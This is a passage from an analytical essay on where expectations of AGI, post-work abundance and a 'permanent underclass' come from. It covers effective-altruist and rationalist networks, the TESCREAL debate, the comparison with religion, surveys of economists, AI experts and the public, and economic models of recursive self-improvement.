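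They could offer grants and careers, which the Extropians never could. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Another group, 80,000 Hours, advised graduates to work on AI risk and advertised jobs at the laboratories. A student could hear about superintelligence at a university society, take the society's career advice, and later receive a salary from donors with the same beliefs.

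### The laboratories and their scenarios

Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, which opened in 2015. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, published in May 2026, quotes both remarks. It also says that many of Anthropic's founders, as well as early backers, had ties to effective altruism. The founders had left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, now wants all AI development to stop until somebody can make it safe.

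Once the laboratories existed, they spread the idea to every new employee through their missions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who joined the company was therefore working, at least officially, towards a machine that could replace most paid labour.

Former employees then brought the expectation to a much larger audience. Aschenbrenner had worked for a philanthropic fund linked to effective altruism before he joined OpenAI. He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI fired him. In about 165 pages, it argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" if the trends in computing power and algorithms continue. Ivanka Trump recommended it online. Aschenbrenner also started an investment firm of the same name, which let investors bet directly on the forecast. Its backers included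 the Collison brothers.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about an imaginary company that automates its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with four others, including Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large rationalist following. Readers can choose between an ending in which AI kills everyone and one in which people keep control and grow rich. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. The writers backed the story with technical forecasts, but many more people read the story than the forecasts. Vivid detail can make a sequence of events seem more probable than it is, even though each added detail makes the whole sequence less likely.

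Talk of a "permanent underclass" spread with even less supporting argument. In 2025 people in and around the AI industry began to joke on social media that they had only a few years to escape it. Kyle Chayka described the joke, and the real fear behind it, in *The New Yorker* that October, and the talk continued into 2026. The reasoning is that once machines do all the work, nobody can get richer by working, so people who own little at that point will stay poor, and so will their children. Rudolf Laine had made a more careful version of this argument in a December 2024 LessWrong essay on why capital would matter more than ever after AGI.

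The joke about a "permanent underclass" builds on an older term. Gunnar Myrdal, who signed *The Triple Revolution*, used "underclass" in 1963 for people whom economic change had left without work. The joke adds "permanent", which would be true only if wages collapsed, owners kept the returns, and no later government ever taxed those owners. People who repeat the phrase seldom give a probability for any of this. It spreads because it is short, frightening and about status. It is also convenient for start-ups, since it gives young engineers a reason to work very long hours in exchange for shares.

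### What the novels contributed

Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist, wrote a series of novels about the Culture, a society run by superintelligent "Minds" for everyone's benefit, without money or compulsory work. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects what technology leaders have said about the books. Musk called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described. Mark Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his book club, and Jeff Bezos tried to adapt the series for television. Hassabis called it "the best picture of a post-AGI future", and Amodei cited it in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The evidence linking Altman to the books is weaker because it comes mostly from commentators.

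Boucher and McAvan see the novels as ready-made justifications for executives, not simply as a future that executives are trying to bring about. They pay particular attention to Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does ugly things for good ends. They argue that a reader who misses Banks's irony can conclude from it that a glorious future excuses unemployment and authoritarian politics now.

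The quotations show that these men admire the books, but not that the books changed any decision. Someone who already wanted to build AGI would probably like novels in which it turns out well. The more modest claim that fiction supplied a picture people could share is easier to accept, and would also explain why many descriptions of life after AGI look alike, with benevolent machines, no money and plenty of leisure. Banks started with kind machines and plentiful goods because he wanted to write about what people would do once they had them, so he did not need to explain how anyone would get there.

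### One family of ideologies?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued in 2023 that a single bundle of ideologies, descended from eugenics, drives the race to build AGI. They named the bundle TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

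*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, who read the movements' own writings, press investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They found that the movements had overlapping members and shared a belief in utopia and apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, and billionaire donors. The link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Torres adds later evidence in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, including an old email to the Extropian list in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence.

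They are plainly right about the overlap, since the same few people appear on the list, at the institute, on the forum and among the laboratories' early funders. It is harder to show that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList", which is a broad definition, and accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits. Good and Simon described the goal before the Extropians existed, and Chinese companies with much weaker ties to this network also pursue AGI. The thesis explains who started DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic much better than it explains why so many others have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars catching up with them.

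In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects that the TESCREAL label groups together people who disagree. Brennan points out that Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone and wants research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Two of the original Extropians, More and Yudkowsky, disagree as sharply. More calls the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, "disastrous", while Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to AGI research. They were still arguing in January 2026, in an online debate that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes.

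Brennan concedes that the two sides share assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. The label is about as informative as "liberal democrat". An outsider can learn from it what a community takes for granted, but little about what any member will do.

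Torres replies that the quarrel is a family dispute and that both sides want the same future in space. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the thesis, claims that fear of an AI apocalypse has pushed members of the bundle to build the technology first. This fits the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, but not MIRI or the many effective altruists who never accepted transhumanism.

The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Brennan's best point is that the main disagreement is about facts. A person who thinks AI may kill everybody within thirty years has a reason to worry even without caring about trillions of future people, so showing that longtermism is a bad moral theory would not address that worry.

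### The comparison with religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by roboticists and futurists with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found people who felt alienated from the present world, expected a perfect new one and hoped to enter it in purified bodies. For Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, the purified body is a machine that holds an uploaded mind. Geraci also argued that such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

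Torres, who grew up evangelical, says that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the Religion News Service article, Torres compares the singularity to the Rapture, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to resurrection. Goertzel had drawn a similar comparison in 2000, after watching a friend find relief from the confusions of ordinary life in the Extropian creed. He thought the creed gave believers certainty and company, much as religion and Marxism do.

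The science writer John Horgan made the comparison more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He cited Yudkowsky's beliefs and a leading geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of things that smart people believe and he finds preposterous. This shows Horgan's initial view but gives readers no reason to share it. People in the industry also use the comparison as an insult. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the preachers of an "apocalypse cult".

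The resemblances to religion are real, but they are mostly in what people hope for, and the grounds for the beliefs differ. Christians who expect the Rapture rely on revelation, while people who expect an intelligence explosion rely on claims about a physical process that others can examine and partly test. Good's argument could fail if each improvement turned out smaller than the last, which researchers could measure. Yudkowsky also reversed his main practical conclusion, which few prophets do. In 1996 he wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and he now thinks that building superintelligence under present conditions would kill everyone.

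Still, people can avoid testing a belief that is testable in principle. Some religious movements survived a failed prediction by setting a new date, and AGI forecasters can do the same. The comparison with religion is most useful as a warning against habits such as treating doubters as unenlightened or reading every event as a sign, but it can't show whether machines will do most work. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

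### The "deep hype" account

A third explanation comes from Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), who argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the predictions persist because their vagueness is useful. Ordinary hype is short-lived because investors leave when a company's promised product disappoints. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so there is no deadline for it to miss.

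He sorts the vagueness into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Venture capitalists benefit from this vagueness because they make their money from a few enormous successes, and a vague promise can appeal to many investors at once. Frightening predictions also help because they keep politicians attentive and make AGI's builders seem indispensable.

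His evidence includes OpenAI raising $40 billion in 2025, then a record for a private technology company, without an agreed definition of what it was trying to build. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed to define AGI for their own purposes as a system that could earn $100 billion in profits. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) identifies a related habit in two essays about AGI. Both present AGI as the next stage of human history, which makes the choices of particular firms and investors look inevitable.

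The account's weakness is that it assumes the conclusion a sceptic would want to draw from it. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but the evidence for that claim has weakened considerably since he wrote. He also says that deep hype often delivers no tangible progress, which is hard to reconcile with AI's recent proofs and AI companies' revenue. Some of the promises also have dates, such as Legg's forecast for 2028, which is now close enough to check.

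One of his examples puts two events in the wrong order. He says that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development came six days after Altman's testimony to the Senate, and that the two events set off a wave of media coverage. By the paper's own dates, the letter came out on March 22, 2023, before Altman testified on May 16.

The account fits the social predictions much better. There is no agreed threshold for the singularity, for "abundance" or for "the gains will reach everyone". An investor can check next year whether a model writes better software, but has no comparable way to check a promise of post-scarcity.

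### When the origin of a belief matters

Some critics judge the ideas by these histories. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that, for some researchers in AI ethics, the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on aligning AI with human values. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Technologies that appear in fiction or attract wild promises can still become real. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after reading H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs. Britain got its railways even though investors in the railway mania of the 1840s lost fortunes to wild promises.

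Boucher and McAvan detest the ideology, and they call the idea that chatbots are on the threshold of true AGI "absurd". Yet they find it "highly credible" that current methods will produce AI with postdoctoral ability in every academic subject between 2027 and 2032. They evidently don't think the politics of the people making a forecast can refute it.

The origin does matter when the belief of other people is the evidence. Someone who can't assess the technical arguments may reason that so many clever people wouldn't all expect AGI without a good reason. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a listener gives a prediction a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks that an informed person is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Five people who reached the belief separately multiply the odds by 2 five times:

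(1 ÷ 4) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or odds of 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89 percent.

If four of them took the belief from the fifth, the odds double only once, to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33 percent. Real cases lie somewhere between, because people usually check at least part of what they are told. Yudkowsky influenced Altman, so the two of them count for less than two separate witnesses. Hinton counts for more because he came from academic research on neural networks and changed his mind in 2023 after seeing what language models could do. For years before that, he had thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away.

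Hiring can also create agreement. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 machine-learning researchers, 2,000 expect AGI within ten years. They are keener than the others to work at a laboratory that is trying to build it, so 8 percent of them join, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The laboratory then employs 160 people who expect AGI within ten years and 80 who don't. Two-thirds of its staff expect AGI soon, compared with a fifth of the profession, even though working there changed nobody's mind. Doubters may also leave sooner, and shares in the company give those who stay a financial reason to hope it succeeds.

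Insiders reply that they also see the evidence first. OpenAI's mathematical papers came from an unreleased model, so an employee who expected a leap in mathematics last summer may have been watching it happen. Both effects are probably at work, and surveys find that laboratory staff expect more from AI than the public does. A few checks can help separate them. If new employees raise their estimates after they arrive, selection can't be the whole explanation. If people keep their beliefs after leaving, at some cost to themselves, money can't be the whole explanation either. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

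A shared background doesn't always produce agreement. Hanson and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropian list, but in 2008 Hanson argued at length against Yudkowsky that progress in AI would be spread across many firms instead of coming suddenly from one. A rationalist who dismisses the singularity may risk the respect of friends, and an academic who takes it seriously may risk the respect of colleagues. Anyone who discounts believers' views because of social pressure therefore has the same reason to discount sceptics' views.

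The origin of the claim that machines can match people at intellectual work matters less every year, because anybody can give a model a hard problem and look at the answer. Insiders' early access puts them at most a few months ahead, and only in knowing what the machines can do. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has seen an economy without wages or a society without scarcity. Predictions about those rest much more on what other people in the network expect, so copying, hiring and the influence of novels should lower a listener's confidence in these predictions most.

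## What surveys of experts, insiders and the public find

People who read the same blogs may agree for poor reasons. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to people outside that network, and asked about AI and the economy separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

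### Capable machines, ordinary growth

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. A task counted only if an AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not businesses were using AI for it.

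On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their combined 61 percent for moderate or rapid progress was close to the AI experts' 62 percent and the public's 59 percent. The superforecasters gave 55 percent.

Yet the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. It had grown by 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years. Most government and private forecasters expect about 2 percent, so the economists were somewhat optimistic, but they still expected an economy much like today's.

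Respondents also said what they would expect if AI reached the rapid level by 2030. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in 2045–49 and of labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050. Participation was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if progress is rapid |
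|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even the AI experts' 5.3 percent is far below explosive growth, which usually means 30 percent a year or more. On the economists' figures, rapid progress would make the American economy about a quarter larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect, a large gain but not post-scarcity. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by then, up from 71 percent in 2023.

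The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about their overall forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives their 80 percent ranges for 2050 as 1.0 to 7.0 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI. Even with slow progress, the economists expected participation to fall to 59.2 percent, mostly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points of the fall equal about 11 million people, which the paper rounds to 10 million.

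Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual ranges and found about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent in 2050 if progress was rapid. Multiplying that by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about 2 percent, a rough estimate of how likely the economists thought it was that fast AI progress this decade would lead to something like a post-work society by 2050. The estimate leaves out the possibility that AI reaches the rapid level after 2030.

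The economists most often said that capable machines would change growth so little because new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Several noted that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts thought scientific breakthroughs would outweigh these obstacles, and a few said that GDP might stop being a useful measure or that the United States might no longer exist.

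The survey closed in February 2026, before most of the year's advances in mathematics, so economists would probably give the rapid scenario more than 14 percent today. Their forecasts of what would happen if progress is rapid are less out of date, because they don't depend on how likely rapid progress is.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for 2050 differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.5 percent with rapid progress and 2.3 percent without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 30 percent. Their forecasts are 2.42 and 2.66 percent, about a quarter of a point apart. Now suppose two others both give rapid progress a 14 percent chance and disagree only about the growth it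 would bring, with one expecting 3.5 percent and the other 15 percent. Their forecasts are 1.6 points apart. If most real disagreements are like the second pair's, the release of a better AI model won't settle them.

### Views on six policies

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies individually: retraining, better unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a guaranteed job, a tax on computing power, and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI.

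About 72 percent of economists supported retraining for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, and 20 percent opposed it. They expected modest benefits. They thought that if AI progress is rapid, retraining would raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, and add 0.2 points to annual growth. They expected the Manhattan Project to add the same amount to growth. They gave the retraining policy only a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

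The public was much keener than economists on broader measures. Fifty-seven percent of the public supported a guaranteed job, compared with only 14 percent of economists, and 57 percent of economists opposed it. The groups were closer on a universal basic income, which 48 percent of the public and 37 percent of economists supported. Forty-six percent of economists opposed the tax on computing power.

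Economists expected a basic income to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. If people left work because they could afford to, someone who wants a post-work society would see that decline as the policy's goal rather than a drawback.

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that answers new questions every month. The panel had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy when Tetlock and Karger (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the April and May 2026 survey round, in which panellists forecast dates for AGI.

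The definition required a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of its useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was only mediocre at diplomacy would not meet the definition.

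The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80 percent chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), not 50 percent. On the same assumption, they gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, which become overall chances of 20 and 60 percent. Their overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s.

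The same experts expect AI to have large effects well before then. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which classes electricity as a technology of the century, agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and the rise of humans as an event of the epoch. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach at least the level of agriculture, well above the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but some experts evidently think AI could remake society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

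Experts' ratings on Silver's scale had risen by 0.20 points in nine months and superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's had barely moved. The panel still seems too cautious about AI's abilities. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026. The AGI dates may also be too late, although a test that covers every desk job depends on what AI does worst, and mathematics is among the things it does best.

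### Inside and outside the laboratories

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but not about what it will do by 2030. Park (2026) gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study.

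| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |
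| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth rates in the bottom row come from Anthropic's economic model, not from respondents' own forecasts. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers about AI's abilities, its adoption and the time it saves into the model. When Karger and colleagues asked people directly about growth in the late 2020s, the median member of the public said 2.4 percent and the median AI expert 2.5 percent.

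The two surveys questioned different people some months apart, but the method probably explains much of the difference. People asked directly about growth tend to start from the growth they are used to, while a model turns their optimism about individual tasks into growth for the whole economy. People who give both kinds of answer may be contradicting themselves, or they may be allowing for obstacles that the task questions didn't cover. Either way, 17.1 percent is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff expect growth of that kind.

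According to Park, beliefs about how much time AI can save account for more of the gap in implied growth than anything else. Anthropic's staff may know more about this than the public, since they use the strongest models every day. They may also be generalising from software work, where AI is unusually helpful, to jobs such as nursing, where their estimates could be badly wrong. Staff had no "don't know" option. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose it, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out, so the public may be less sure of its views than the percentages suggest.

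In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that insiders and outsiders share a view of how AI affects jobs but differ about how capable it will be. This can be consistent with Karger and colleagues' finding that economic effects are the main source of disagreement, because that study compared experts with one another, while Sacher and colleagues compared one company with a whole country, and because people can agree about unemployment but disagree about growth.

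Anthropic (2026) surveyed almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64 percent worried about AI causing job losses. People who used AI at work every day were less likely to worry (54 percent) than people who never did (70 percent). Daily users may have learned where AI falls short, or found ways to make themselves more useful with it. They may also have liked new technology to begin with.

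LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have a tradition of informal polls asking what year the singularity will happen. These are useful mainly for learning what regular readers think. Each person decides what "singularity" means, and those who expect no singularity have no year to give. Suppose 100 people see such a poll, 40 skip it because they think a singularity will never happen, and the other 60 give years with a median of 2040. The poll's result is 2040, though only about 30 of the 100 expect a singularity by then.

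### Two outlooks on risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. He found that their beliefs tended to cluster around two views of AI. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Experts who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

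The experts who saw AI as a tool wanted people to build AGI sooner, but Field didn't ask when they expected it to be built.

"Two worldviews" is a slightly exaggerated name for these patterns. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Many experts also held views from both sides. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

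Field suggests that some scepticism about risk comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 15 percent of the experts who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the worry may have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also had the experts read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies, and their opinions hardly changed. A few pages may be too little to persuade anyone, but the result doesn't support Field's suggestion.

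### How samples and wording change the answers

People who answer long surveys about AI are unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) finished. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the participants "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the group that included Nobel laureates and other famous names, and 63 percent had never published in one of the five top journals. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the main results, but these adjustments can't correct for an interest in AI, and people who think the subject is nonsense are unlikely to spend eight hours on it. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a fellowship he took part in.

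Similar questions can also get nearly the same answers from experts but very different ones from the public. The Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the figures were 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public. Pew offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, and a third of the public chose it, which may explain part of the gap. People who join a forecasting panel may also be more hopeful than other people.

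Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change people's answers. In 2023 the institute asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median among those who answered in percentages was 5 percent, or 1 in 20. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. Many people apparently have no settled number in mind and choose one that sounds small, as 5 percent does on a scale from 0 to 100.

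AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and others. The median date for AI outperforming humans at all *tasks* was 2047, but the median for automating all *occupations* was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Quoting only one of them can make researchers seem to expect full automation either fairly soon or much later.

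Critics pointed out in late 2025 that the panel's original question about slow, moderate and rapid progress had no option below the slow scenario, which already included robots that can load a dishwasher. People who expected AI to stall therefore had to pick "slow". One of the researchers replied that respondents only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" covered everything below it, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. This is a fair defence, but the labels may still have nudged people towards expecting more progress. The three scenarios in the economists' survey are very similar to the panel's, so the economists' 39 percent for slow progress also includes the chance of hardly any progress.

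The other problem was more serious. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. These are different quantities, because someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23 even if they think it has no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that experts expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

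### Do the beliefs come as a package?

The public accepts only some of the predictions. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. Economists divide the predictions differently, expecting much more capable machines but roughly normal growth.

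Group averages can't show whether the same individuals hold two beliefs. If 45 percent of people expect faster growth and 55 percent expect fewer jobs, the share who expect both could be anything from zero to 45 percent. Researchers have to compare each person's answers, as Field did for beliefs about risk and Sacher and colleagues did for work. Their results suggest that people who expect capable machines also tend to expect displacement. Consistent with this, every group in Karger and colleagues' survey expected fewer people in the labour force if AI progressed faster.

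These surveys give little sign that people who expect very capable machines also expect plenty for everyone, apart from the many technologists who talk as though abundance follows once the machines are good enough. Economists who imagined rapid progress expected the country to become richer and the top tenth to own an even larger share of its wealth. Anthropic's staff expect AI to take over most of their work, but that is not a forecast of who would receive the income.

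## What economic models say about runaway growth, wages and scarcity

Economists put the assumptions behind forecasts like these into equations. They can then work out which assumptions must be true for growth to run away, wages to collapse or scarcity to end, and sometimes how to check them. This doesn't let them predict what will happen in 2045.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

Good didn't work out whether each round of an intelligence explosion would take more or less time than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

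speed of improvement = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI means how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41 percent faster, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles.

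With human researchers, R grows only as fast as firms can hire. If AI systems do the research, R rises as they improve. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is then proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, and it is steady if they are equal. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and the technology's first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity after about three years and five months. If instead λ is 0.5 and β is 1, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, so progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

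If a model predicts infinite growth, something outside the model would have to stop that growth, because no real quantity becomes infinite. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 1960 model in which accelerating growth made the human population infinite by 2026. The model fitted past data well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

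In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument with three premises. The first is that a machine as intelligent as a person (AI) will exist before long. The second is that one more intelligent than any person (AI+) will follow soon after, and the third is that this will lead to one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse (AI++). Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. The timescales are loose, since "before long" might mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. A sceptic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk complained in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three terms. The comparison with a mouse gives AI++ a rough meaning, but not a measurable one.

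The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent machines improves by a similar proportion. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad replies that the Turing example is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that improvement stays proportional through many rounds. The example also relies on equating intelligence with skill at design, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers accepted that the thesis might fail. If a 10 percent improvement in machines led to one of 5 percent,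 then 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent.

Thorstad also gives five general reasons for doubt:

- Sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, after inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
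- One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

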